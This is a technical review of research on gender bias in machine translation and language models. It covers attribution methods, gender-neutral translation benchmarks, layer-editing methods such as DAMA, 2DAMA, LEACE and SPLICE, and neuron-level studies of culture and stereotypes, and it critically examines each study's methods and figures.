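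The gender of the second person may explain Flan-T5's Spanish result better than attribution does. In the most successful prompt, six of the eight people in the examples are women, which could make the model more likely to use feminine forms in general. Making the second person feminine too wouldn't lower its WinoMT score, a weakness that also affects the fine-tuning results of Saunders and Byrne. The examples can also teach the model vocabulary. Attanasio and colleagues think Flan-T5 stopped translating "clerk" as *secretario* because the English word appears in the examples.

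The best guided version did beat the random examples by a statistically significant margin in both languages. However, the significance test resampled the WinoMT sentences, which doesn't show how much the result would change with a different set of four examples. A better experiment would compare many guided sets with many random ones, treating the second person the same way in both. It could also include sets with the *highest* pronoun scores, because if those worked equally well, attribution would be adding nothing.

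The results also don't include general translation quality with the examples in the prompt, so it is unclear whether the gain came with worse translation overall. In one of the sentences shown as a success, the model corrected the clerk's gender but misspelled *carpintero* (carpenter) as *carpentero*.

None of this refutes the diagnosis that models make too little use of the pronoun, and the prompt experiments by Sant and colleagues also support it. But attribution scores have not been proven to be a good way to choose examples.

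### Why one gender and not the other

Another problem with these scores is that they measure contributions to the whole word, not just to its gender. Sarti and colleagues give a Dutch example in which a model translated "The teacher loses her job" with *zijn* (his). The English word that contributed most to *zijn* was "her", with a score of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for "teacher". The model evidently used "her" to choose a possessive, but got the gender from somewhere else.

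Contrastive explanations deal with this by asking why a model chose one word instead of another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted several attribution methods in this way. In one version, the score for an input word with vector *x*ᵢ is

score(*i*) = *x*ᵢ · ∇ᵢ [ *q*(chosen word) − *q*(alternative) ]

where *q* is the model's output for a word and ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to *x*ᵢ. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary explanation mostly gives credit to "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". Asking why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" gives the credit to "dog". In tests where grammar determines the right word, contrastive scores also picked out the words responsible more reliably than ordinary ones.

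Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, used this approach to find out what influences a model's choice of gender when the source gives no cue to the person's gender. They had OPUS-MT translate 60 natural English sentences into German, such as "For someone who is normally a business writer, that is very valuable". The model made the person masculine in 88.3% of them. They then wrote a version of each translation with the opposite gender and calculated which English words had favoured the model's choice at the first point where the two versions differed, for example at *der* or *die*.

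They compared the results with an earlier study in which 20 people per sentence had marked any words that affected their impression of the person's gender. The participants had marked up to 83% of the highest-scoring words. Nouns (31%) and verbs (28.7%) made up most of the high-scoring words.

This overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because 20 people could each mark any words they liked, so a large part of a sentence may end up marked, and the study has no comparison with randomly chosen words. The figure falls to 68% if only words marked by at least two people count. Agreement about which words matter also doesn't mean agreement about gender. A majority of annotators saw the person as a woman in a third of the sentences, while the model used the feminine in only 11.7%. The analysis also leaves out the noun for the person, such as "writer", which is an obvious place to look for a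 stereotype. Hackenbuchner and colleagues don't claim to explain the model faithfully, and they didn't test whether removing the high-scoring words changed the gender in the translation.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) did run such a test in *The Unheard Alternative*, which covers speech translation. If a speaker says "I was curious", an Italian translation needs *curiosa* for a woman or *curioso* for a man, and the model may take the gender from the voice. The researchers masked parts of the recording and measured the effect on both words. They noticed that the usual contrastive score, which subtracts one change in probability from the other, stops being contrastive when one word is much more likely than the other. They replaced it with

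relative score = *p*(*t*) / (*p*(*t*) + *p*(*f*)) − *p̃*(*t*) / (*p̃*(*t*) + *p̃*(*f*))

where *t* is the chosen word, *f* is the alternative, and *p̃* is a probability after masking. The numbers below are invented.

| Part of the recording masked | *curiosa* | *curioso* | Difference score | Relative score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 1% | | |
| A part that identifies the word "curious" | 30% | 0.5% | 0.295 | 0 |
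| A part that indicates gender | 40% | 21% | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Masking the sound of "curious" halves both probabilities but leaves the balance between the genders unchanged, so the relative score is correctly zero. The difference score is still almost as high as for the part that indicates gender. In English-to-French translation, the difference scores had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive scores, compared with 0.33 for the relative scores.

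Conti and colleagues then removed the 5% of the recording with the highest relative scores. Where the French translation still contained one of the two forms, more than 70% of the feminine words became masculine. No more than about 30% of the masculine words became feminine, however much of the recording they removed. A natural explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that the model uses the masculine by default and the feminine only when there is evidence for it, so there is little masculine evidence to remove. The difference between the genders was smaller in models with another design. Still, removing the highlighted parts changed the output in the predicted direction, which is stronger evidence than a score alone.

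A translation system shouldn't necessarily use a speaker's voice to decide gender. Conti and colleagues point out that doing so could produce worse translations for transgender people and people with voice impairments.

### Gender-neutral translation

When the source doesn't give someone's gender, a translator can often avoid choosing one. Gender-neutral translation does this through ordinary means, such as collective nouns and rephrasing, rather than new endings or paired masculine and feminine forms. A German translator can replace *die Rentner* (the pensioners, masculine) with *die Menschen in Rente* (people in retirement), and an Italian translator can replace *i pensionati* with *le persone in pensione*. *Persone* is grammatically feminine, but it refers to people of any gender.

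Neutral wording avoids both defaulting to the masculine and guessing someone's gender, but it takes skill. One professional translator made "Pensioners are in favour" neutral in Spanish by writing *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, which means only that some pensioners are in favour. Flan-T5 sometimes avoided gender by accident, by replacing "the employee" with the Spanish pronoun *le*, which doesn't show that the person was an employee. Neutral wording also doesn't make nonbinary people visible the way new pronouns and endings are meant to.

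Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, tested whether language models can produce gender-neutral translations, and whether they do so only when appropriate. Their test set, mGeNTE, has 1,500 European Parliament sentences for each target language (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half of the sentences contain a gender cue and should get a gendered translation, while the rest should get a neutral one.

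Scoring is difficult because there are many good answers. When three professionals made the same sentences neutral, all three used the same wording only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language. GPT-4o therefore served as the judge, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of 1,000 translations. It counts a translation as neutral only if every reference to a person is neutral, so a translation with one masculine adjective for a person fails.

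Five open-weight models labelled each source sentence as gendered or neutral and then translated it. The prompt contained four examples, and some versions also included guidelines on neutral wording. The models were good at labelling, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94. They also translated most sentences with a gender cue correctly. But they often gave gendered translations of sentences they had labelled "neutral", in many cases more than half the time. Results were worst in Italian and Greek. The Italian result is surprising because the models' general translation quality in Italian was high.

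Savoldi and colleagues used attribution to study this gap in Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the models at neutral translation. They scored the parts of the prompt using a different method from integrated gradients. The label depended mostly on the description of the task, while the translation depended more on the guidelines and on the neutral translations in the examples. The label "neutral" contributed about as much to gendered translations as to neutral ones, so the model's correct classification seems to have had little influence on what it wrote next.

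Words such as "he" and "her" were often among the top contributors when the model chose the label "gendered", but the source sentence contributed very little when the model chose "neutral". Savoldi and colleagues suggest that the model simply checks for gendered words and defaults to "neutral" if there are none. This strategy works well on mGeNTE, which defines a neutral sentence as one without such words.

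The attribution results fit the effects of changing the prompt. Neutral translation was most accurate when the prompt included both the guidelines and an instruction describing the model as a specialist in gender-neutral language, and least accurate when it included neither. Larger models benefited most from these additions. Clear guidelines therefore seem more useful for users than asking the model to classify the sentence first. Other researchers have since looked for ways to control neutral wording inside the model, as in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026).

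## Editing the layers that carry stereotypes, 2023 to 2025

Adding examples to a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the stereotypes return when the examples are removed. In *Debiasing Algorithm Through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) instead looked for the layers that turn an occupation into "he" or "she" and permanently changed those layers' weights. Their method, DAMA, was for English text. A later version, 2DAMA, also covers translation.

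### Separating stereotypes from factual gender

The researchers studied LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and recorded the difference between two probabilities:

*y* = *P*(he) − *P*(she)

Human raters had also given each occupation a stereotype score *x*ₛ and a factual score *x*_f, both running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard" has a stereotype score of 0.6 and a factual score of 0. A regression over all the prompts then estimates how much each score influences the model:

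*y* = *a*ₛ*x*ₛ + *a*_f*x*_f + *b*

Here *b* is the model's general preference for "he". An ideal model would have a large *a*_f, with *a*ₛ and *b* at zero. LLaMA 7B had an *a*ₛ of 0.235, an *a*_f of 0.320 and a *b* of 0.072. For "lifeguard", the regression predicts a difference of 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 = 0.213, but in the sentence above the model gave "he" a probability of 26% and "she" 11%, a difference of 0.15. The regression explained about half of the variation between prompts, so the coefficients describe a tendency that individual sentences can differ from.

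### Causal tracing

To find the layers responsible, the researchers used causal tracing, a relative of causal mediation analysis that hides a word with noise instead of replacing it with another word. It takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the output of every feed-forward layer at every word.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding of "lifeguard". The noise has to be strong enough to hide the stereotype but not so strong that it hides the fact that the sentence is about a person.
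3. In the restored runs, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved output, from one layer at one word. If the preference for "he" returns, that output was enough to carry it.

They then fitted the regression to the restored runs separately for each layer and position. This gave two maps of the model, one for stereotypes and one for factual gender.

In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, tracing showed that the feed-forward layers that mattered most were layers 0 to 5 at the occupation and layers 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt. The researchers judged the upper group better to edit because it seemed to carry less factual gender information and they expected changes there to generalise better to occupations they hadn't used. They edited layers 21 to 29, which only partly overlap with that group.

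### Projecting gender out of the weights

DAMA treats a feed-forward layer as a memory that receives one vector (the key) and returns another (the value). The key for a prompt is the vector inside the layer at the last word. To find the values, the researchers searched for one layer output that would make the model continue with "he", one for "she" and one for "they".

A statistical method called partial least squares then finds the directions in the layer's output that best predict these gendered values. In LLaMA 7B, the researchers removed 256 such directions out of 4,096. If *P* projects a vector onto those directions, *I* is the identity matrix and *W* is the layer's output matrix, the edit is

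*W*′ = (*I* − *P*)*W*

This resembles hard debiasing of word embeddings, but it removes many directions instead of one and acts on what a layer adds to the model's vectors. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the edited model runs at the same speed.

| Model | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
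| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, changed little, and accuracy on science and general-knowledge questions mostly fell only slightly. The 65B model's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell more, from 73.9% to 67.7%.

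DAMA almost eliminated the stereotype coefficient in the 7B model, but it also cut the factual coefficient by 88%. For a word with a factual score of 1 and a stereotype score of 0, the regression predicts that "he" was 39 percentage points more likely than "she" before the edit and 3 points more likely after it. For example, after the prompt "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%, although "boy" is male by definition. In the larger models too, the factual coefficient fell by almost as large a percentage as the stereotype coefficient.

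The measure *y* can also shrink because the two pronouns together become less likely. After the prompt "The nurse laughed because", the edit lowered the probability of "she" from 39% to 5% and raised that of "he" from 4% to 5%. This made the two equally likely, but their combined probability fell from 43% to 10%, and the model more often continued with words like "the" or "it".

The stereotypes also persisted in other tasks. On WinoBias, the accuracy gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences fell only from 40.3 to 31.5 points.

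Two other ways of changing the same layers had different problems. Fine-tuning with a small number of added weights cut the stereotype coefficient to 0.144 and kept more of the factual one (0.261), but perplexity almost doubled, to 51.1. MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts in a model, lowered the stereotype coefficient only to 0.209. The fact-editing methods can also overcorrect. In an example from *LFTF* (2025), a model gave "she" a 53% probability and "he" 2% after "The nurse smiled because", but editing raised "he" to 100%.

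### Concept erasure with LEACE

DAMA has no way of telling a stereotype from a fact when it removes a direction. Its successor, 2DAMA, builds on LEACE, a method of concept erasure. LEACE looks for the smallest change to a model's vectors that removes all linear correlation with a concept. If *x* is a vector from the model and *z* represents the concept, LEACE chooses the matrix *P* that minimises

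E ‖*Px* − *x*‖²

subject to

Cov(*Px*, *z*) = 0

The first line is the average squared change to the vectors. The constraint guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the result. The solution is

*P* = *I* − *W*⁺Π*W*

where *W* now stands for "whitening", which rescales the vectors so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally. Π projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after whitening, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. As *LEACE* (2023) explains, applying the finished formula doesn't require labels for new text. This matters in a translation system, since nobody will have marked which words in a user's sentence carry a stereotype.

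Suppose that a model's vectors have only two numbers, already whitened. The stereotype score has a covariance of (0.4, 0.3) with them, and factual gender has a covariance of (0, 0.5). The stereotype therefore lies along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and LEACE removes each vector's component in that direction:

*x*′ = *x* − (0.8*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂) × (0.8, 0.6)

The stereotype covariance becomes (0, 0), as the constraint requires, but the factual covariance changes from (0, 0.5) to (−0.24, 0.32). A later layer that uses only the second number would receive a factual signal 36% weaker. LEACE makes the smallest possible change overall, but it does not account for which parts of the vector are worth keeping.

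### Sparing factual gender

In 2025, Limisiewicz and colleagues developed 2DAMA, which modifies LEACE to take account of factual gender and, like DAMA, applies the result to a layer's weights. They used prompts with 219 occupations, as well as 13 pairs of words with a factual gender, such as "king" and "queen". 2DAMA calculates how strongly each direction in a layer's output is associated with stereotypes and with factual gender, and erases only some of the directions.

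The 2DAMA paper first proves that LEACE leaves factual gender untouched if the stereotype and factual gender signals lie in completely separate directions and are independent given the model's vectors. The paper acknowledges that real models are unlikely to meet these conditions, so 2DAMA gives up the guarantee and uses a threshold, *t*, instead.

The paper describes this threshold in two contradictory ways. Its main text says that 2DAMA erases a direction if its correlation with factual gender is *t* times higher than its correlation with stereotypes. A figure caption says that 2DAMA *keeps* a direction if its stereotypical covariance is below the threshold. The paper also calls *t* the "bias-to-feature threshold", which suggests the rule

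keep the direction if stereotypical covariance / factual covariance < *t*

Two invented directions show the difference when *t* is 0.05, the value in most of the experiments.

| Direction | Stereotypical covariance | Factual covariance | Ratio | Caption's rule | Main text's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 | Erase | Erase |
| B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.03 | Keep | Erase |

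Ordinary LEACE would erase both directions because its constraint doesn't allow even direction B's small stereotypical covariance. The caption's rule removes 95% of the stereotypical covariance and keeps 92% of the factual covariance. The main text's rule would instead erase direction B, which 2DAMA should protect.

The paper's results show that the caption is right. In layer 26 of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased 712 directions and kept 12, which contained 31% of the factual covariance but only 0.4% of the stereotypical covariance. Under the rule in the main text, the directions 2DAMA kept would have been mostly stereotypical. The main text therefore seems to have the rule reversed by mistake.

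2DAMA removes many directions because it represents the stereotype with whole vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with only two values, such as man and woman. Unlike DAMA, LEACE doesn't require choosing in advance how many directions to erase.

The table shows how much this helped in English. Each cell gives the stereotype coefficient followed by the factual one.

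| Model | Original | DAMA | DAMA with LEACE | 2DAMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.144 / 0.205 | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.128 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.099 / 0.160 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.119 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.333 | 0.069 / 0.090 | 0.084 / 0.157 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

2DAMA kept more factual gender information than DAMA with LEACE, but it also kept more of the stereotype. The trade-off clearly improved only in Llama 2 13B, where the factual coefficient was 1.7 times the stereotype coefficient after 2DAMA and 1.6 times after the other two methods. In Llama 3, the ratio was 1.5 after 2DAMA and 1.9 after LEACE alone, so 2DAMA mostly made a weaker edit there.

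2DAMA removed about 99% of the stereotypical covariance in each of the 12 layers it edited in Llama 2 13B, yet the stereotype coefficient only halved. The edit changes what those feed-forward layers add to the vectors, but not what earlier layers and attention heads have already added, which is probably where much of the stereotype comes from.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, replaced the threshold with an exact second constraint. If *f* is factual gender, their method, SPLICE, also requires that

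Cov(*Px*, *f*) = Cov(*x*, *f*)

In the two-dimensional example, both methods move each vector along the stereotype direction (0.8, 0.6), but SPLICE moves it until the first coordinate is zero. This gives *x*′ = (0, *x*₂ − 0.75*x*₁), which removes the stereotypical covariance and leaves the factual covariance at (0, 0.5). SPLICE also changes the vectors more, with an average squared change of 1.56, compared with 1 for the other method.

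Holstege and colleagues tested this on DAMA's occupation prompts. They measured the odds of "he" against "she", which don't shrink if both pronouns merely become rarer. In Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in the stereotype score multiplied those odds by 3.59. LEACE reduced this multiplier to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect. The multiplier for factual gender went from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE and 24.27 with SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with SPLICE. Preserving the covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. These results come from editing only the last layer's vectors, and SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

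### Translation into German and Czech

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model built on Llama 2, to reduce bias in translation. Their German prompts contain an English sentence such as "There is the plumber" and the beginning of its translation, *Da ist*, so the next word has to be *der* or *die*. Czech has no articles, so the Czech prompts stop before other gendered words, such as *ten* or *ta* ("that") and *byl* or *byla* ("was").

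They edited 11 layers and tested the results with WinoMT. They also measured translation quality on other text with chrF, which compares short sequences of letters with those in a reference translation. The quality scores below are for translation out of English.

| Target language | Method | ΔS | ΔG | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 58.1 |
| German | DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
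| German | 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 54.8 |
| German | 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 55.4 |
| Czech | Original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 53.8 |
| Czech | DAMA with LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 | 50.1 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 49.9 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 50.4 |

With the lower threshold, German ΔS fell by about a quarter and ΔG stayed small, which is the best evidence that the method reduces stereotyping in translation. In Czech, ΔS fell by almost a third, but ΔG rose from 2.1 to 14.6. A shift towards masculine forms for everyone would produce the same pattern. The researchers don't report WinoMT accuracy or Minimal Pair Accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in Czech ΔS comes from the model following the pronoun.

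The Czech prompts may also be a poor match for the task. Almost every German WinoMT translation involves a choice between *der* and *die*. A Czech translation of "the doctor" usually has no word like *ten* or *ta*, so the noun is the first word to show the gender.

Raising the threshold to 1 preserves every direction that is more closely tied to factual gender than to stereotypes. Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend this setting for reducing ΔG, and it halved ΔG in Czech. In German, however, ΔG went from 3.3 to −10.1, so the model went from handling men better to handling women better, and by a wider margin.

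On BUG, a test similar to WinoMT but made of naturally occurring sentences, the lower threshold reduced ΔS from 7.8 to 4.4 in German and from 11.7 to 4.5 in Czech. ΔG fell from 32.5 to 27.8 in German and rose from 9.2 to 11.0 in Czech.

Translation quality, measured by chrF, fell by 3.3 points into German and 3.9 into Czech. COMET, a second quality measure, also dropped slightly. For translation into English, chrF fell by only 0.3 points from German and 0.5 from Czech. One plausible explanation is that the erased directions also help with ordinary gender agreement in German and Czech.

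### Prompts in one language, effects in another

If a model stores stereotypes in a form that its languages share, editing it with German prompts should also reduce bias in Czech. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested this with the lower threshold. They wrote no Russian prompts, so every Russian result depends on transfer from other languages. Each cell below gives ΔS followed by ΔG.

| Language of the prompts | German | Czech | Russian |
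| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No editing | 30.5 / 3.7 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 25.7 |
| English | 28.5 / 11.1 | 21.2 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 / 3.3 | 15.1 / 21.6 | 4.0 / 31.3 |
| Czech | 24.3 / 6.2 | 17.2 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 32.0 |
| All three | 24.0 / 8.1 | 18.7 / 23.2 | 1.3 / 33.4 |

The ΔS of 14.4 for German prompts and German translations doesn't match the 22.6 in the main results, although the method, threshold and number of layers are the same. The Czech figures differ slightly too (17.2 and 18.0). The ΔG scores are identical in both places, which suggests that the figures come from the same edited models and that at least one ΔS score is wrong.

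The error affects how much the prompt language seems to matter. If 14.4 is right, German prompts reduced stereotyping in German far more than Czech prompts did. If 22.6 is right, Czech prompts worked nearly as well as German ones. Either way, German prompts reduced ΔS in Czech more than Czech prompts did.

ΔS fell in all 12 combinations of prompts and target language, so the edits transfer. But ΔG rose in every combination except German prompts with German translations. In Russian, the masculine advantage was already large, and it grew with every set of prompts. Part of what transfers may therefore be a stronger masculine default.

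The edit may transfer between German and Czech because it changes how the model represents English occupation words, rather than because the model has one shared store of stereotypes for both languages. Every translation prompt contains an English sentence with one of the same 219 occupations. The English prompts, which ask for "he", "she" or "they" and involve no translation, had the least effect on ΔS in both German and Czech. Researchers could test which explanation is right by translating from a language other than English.

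### Did the researchers need to locate the bias?

Months before DAMA appeared, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in changing it, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts, such as which country a university is in, using GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion parameters. They then overwrote each fact at different layers with ROME, a fact-editing method whose designers had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit.

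Tracing didn't predict where the edits would work. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that almost any layer worked. ROME averaged over 96% success at every layer tested except the last, so there was little left for tracing to explain.

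Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that tracing shows where information is present as the model processes a sentence, whereas editing depends on where a change can override that information. They also caution that they tested only simple facts, short English prompts and two fairly small models.

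In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced gender bias in GPT-J and GPT2-XL. They found the strongest effects in the bottom feed-forward layers at the occupation word and in the top attention layers at the end of the sentence. They edited the bottom layers to make "he" and "she" equally likely, then applied the same method to higher layers. The table gives the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points.

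| Layers edited | Llama-7B, occupation prompts | Llama-7B, WinoBias | GPT-J, occupation prompts | GPT-J, WinoBias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.96 | 19.24 | 23.38 | 19.87 |
| Bottom | 5.69 | 6.25 | 7.48 | 9.06 |
| Middle | 12.31 | 10.80 | 12.80 | 12.88 |
| Top | 18.04 | 21.39 | 23.13 | 28.10 |

Here the layers that tracing had picked out were clearly the best ones to edit. Cai and colleagues take this as proof of their tracing results, but it seems to contradict DAMA, which edited the upper layers of the same 7B model. Both studies found an early site and a late one, but their methods act at different words, which may resolve the conflict. Cai and colleagues designed their edit to change a layer's output at the occupation word. By the top layers, attention heads have probably already copied the occupation's gender to the end of the sentence, so the change comes too late. DAMA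 calculates its projection from vectors at the last word, where the upper layers still matter.

A third method, *BiasEdit*, also worked best on the upper layers. It trains small networks to calculate changes to a model's weights. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced bias to both the bottom and upper feed-forward layers, but found that editing the bottom ones did more harm to the model's general language ability. Editing the upper layers of Llama 3 8B reduced the share of gender items on which the model preferred the stereotype from 72% to 49%, close to the ideal of 50%, but its ability to prefer meaningful sentences to meaningless ones also fell by 13 points.

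A successful edit is also weak evidence that researchers have found the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited attention heads in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 of them, to make the model more truthful. When they added a fixed vector to 16 heads, heads chosen by probing worked much better than random ones. When they optimised the edit by training, random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five each made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did. The results for random heads in Chintam and colleagues' WinoBias test support the same conclusion.

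Locating the layers that carry stereotypes may still help with simple edits. DAMA and 2DAMA calculate their projections directly instead of training the edited layers, so they may depend more on the choice of layers than an optimised edit would. But Limisiewicz and colleagues didn't test their choice against the obvious alternatives. Their search for the best settings always started at the same layer and varied how many of the following layers to include. They did find that editing the last two layers made both bias and perplexity worse, which fits a tracing result suggesting that those layers counteract the bias.

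There is even less evidence about which layers carry stereotypes in translation. Limisiewicz and colleagues report no causal tracing of ALMA-R. They started editing two-thirds of the way up the model, as they had for English, and then searched for the best threshold and number of layers. In translation, the model must combine an English pronoun with an occupation and choose a German or Czech form, which could involve different layers from choosing "he" or "she" in English. Applying the same edit to an equal number of lower or randomly chosen layers in ALMA-R would show whether the choice of layers matters.

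## Neurons tied to cultures and to stereotypes, 2025 to 2026

DAMA and 2DAMA edit whole layers. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, each of those layers has about 14,000 neurons. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to find the few neurons that matter for a particular culture or stereotype. They disagree about where these neurons are, even within the same model, mainly because they use different search methods.

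### Activation probability entropy

One approach is to look for neurons that are active in some texts and inactive in others. Tang and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2024 to find neurons specific to one language. For each language *k*, a program counts the share of tokens on which a neuron has a positive activation, *p*ₖ. It divides this by the sum of the shares for all the languages to get *p*′ₖ, then calculates the entropy:

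*H* = −Σₖ *p*′ₖ log₂ *p*′ₖ

The entropy is low when a neuron is active mostly in one language. The table shows three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Danish | German | Persian | Shares after division | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 |
| B | 45% | 4% | 1% | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.9% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.54 |

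Neuron A has the highest entropy possible with three languages, and neuron B looks specific to Danish. Neuron C is almost never active, but it has the same entropy as B because the division removes the overall level of activity. The method therefore also requires a neuron to be active often enough in at least one language.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used this method to separate culture from language. They calculated each neuron's entropy on Wikipedia articles in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and then on MUREL, their collection of proverbs, poems, survey answers, slang and other texts from the six corresponding cultures. Each time, they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. A neuron in the Danish culture set but not in the Danish language set counted as a "pure" culture neuron.

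On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons in the four models were pure, and most were in the upper layers. Switching off one culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting texts from that culture and had little effect on texts from other cultures. Switching off an equal number of random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off only the pure neurons had about 76% of the effect of switching off all the culture neurons.

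These results show that the neurons matter for predicting the texts in MUREL, but not that they encode culture. MUREL represents German culture with texts in German, for example, so only the comparison with Wikipedia separates culture from language. Wikipedia contains little slang, dialect or poetry, so a neuron that responds to informal German could count as a German culture neuron. The share of pure neurons also depends on the cutoff, since a neuron that narrowly misses the 1% cutoff for language counts as pure.

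Namazifard and Galke found no neuron that was specific to all six cultures, and they take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method makes this result almost inevitable, because it excludes neurons with high entropy, and a neuron that is equally active for every culture has the highest possible entropy.

### Finding culture neurons by their effect on answers

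Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that activation frequency is a poor way to find neurons tied to culture. In a Danish sentence, nearly every word is Danish, but perhaps only one or two concern Danish culture. A neuron that helps a model recall a Mexican snack might therefore be active as rarely as neuron C. The entropy method also treats negative activations as inactivity, although they can carry information.

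They instead scored each neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer to a question about everyday life:

score = *n* × ∂*P*(correct answer) / ∂*n*

The score estimates how much the probability would fall if the neuron's activation, *n*, were zero. The researchers used BLEnD questions about food, sport and work to find the neurons, and questions about education, family and holidays to test them.

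A high-scoring neuron might only help with multiple-choice questions in general, so the researchers subtracted its score on the same answer options with the question removed. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on reading exercises in which the answer was a country named in the passage. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these exercises from 100% to 0% without this exclusion, but only to 96% with it.

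The remaining "culture-general" neurons made up less than 1% of the total in all six models tested and were mostly in the lower and middle feed-forward layers. Each cell below gives accuracy for the original model, then with these neurons switched off, then with an equal number of random neurons switched off instead.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday life (BLEnD) | 64.2 / 37.9 / 63.6 | 60.2 / 32.2 / 57.8 |
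| Cultural knowledge | 78.1 / 62.0 / 77.3 | 70.5 / 36.9 / 67.3 |
| Etiquette | 58.5 / 52.0 / 57.6 | 47.7 / 37.7 / 43.9 |
| Common sense | 79.7 / 75.1 / 79.2 | 76.7 / 52.0 / 72.8 |
| Matching questions to passages | 75.4 / 72.8 / 75.5 | 64.4 / 48.6 / 55.8 |

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that these neurons support cultural understanding and matter little for general language ability. The Gemma results support this well. In Llama, however, accuracy on common-sense questions fell by almost 25 points, so the neurons in that model matter for more than cultural understanding.

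Which neurons are selected also depends on the test. When Yamamoto and colleagues used etiquette questions to search Gemma, they again found about 8,000 neurons, but only 1,347 were the same as before. Individual neurons seem to hold pieces of knowledge rather than a general signal that a question is about culture. The highest-scoring neuron helped with only 29% of the questions, and these came from many countries and topics.

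They also looked for neurons specific to each of eight countries and ranked 16 cultures by how much accuracy fell when those neurons were turned off. Turning off the Mexican neurons reduced accuracy most on questions about Mexico (average rank 1.2), followed by Spain (3.8). This suggests that related cultures share neurons, but the pattern is uneven. When the Chinese neurons were turned off, Spain was the most affected foreign culture and South Korea was among the least affected.

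When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the entropy method on Gemma 3 12B, they found only 60 pure Danish neurons and 80 pure German ones. Switching off the pure neurons barely changed how well the model predicted text from the matching culture. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that neurons found by the entropy method mainly respond to word patterns typical of a language, which fits the concern about slang and dialect. The failed replication is not conclusive, however, because they used the instruction-tuned model, while Namazifard and Galke used the base model.

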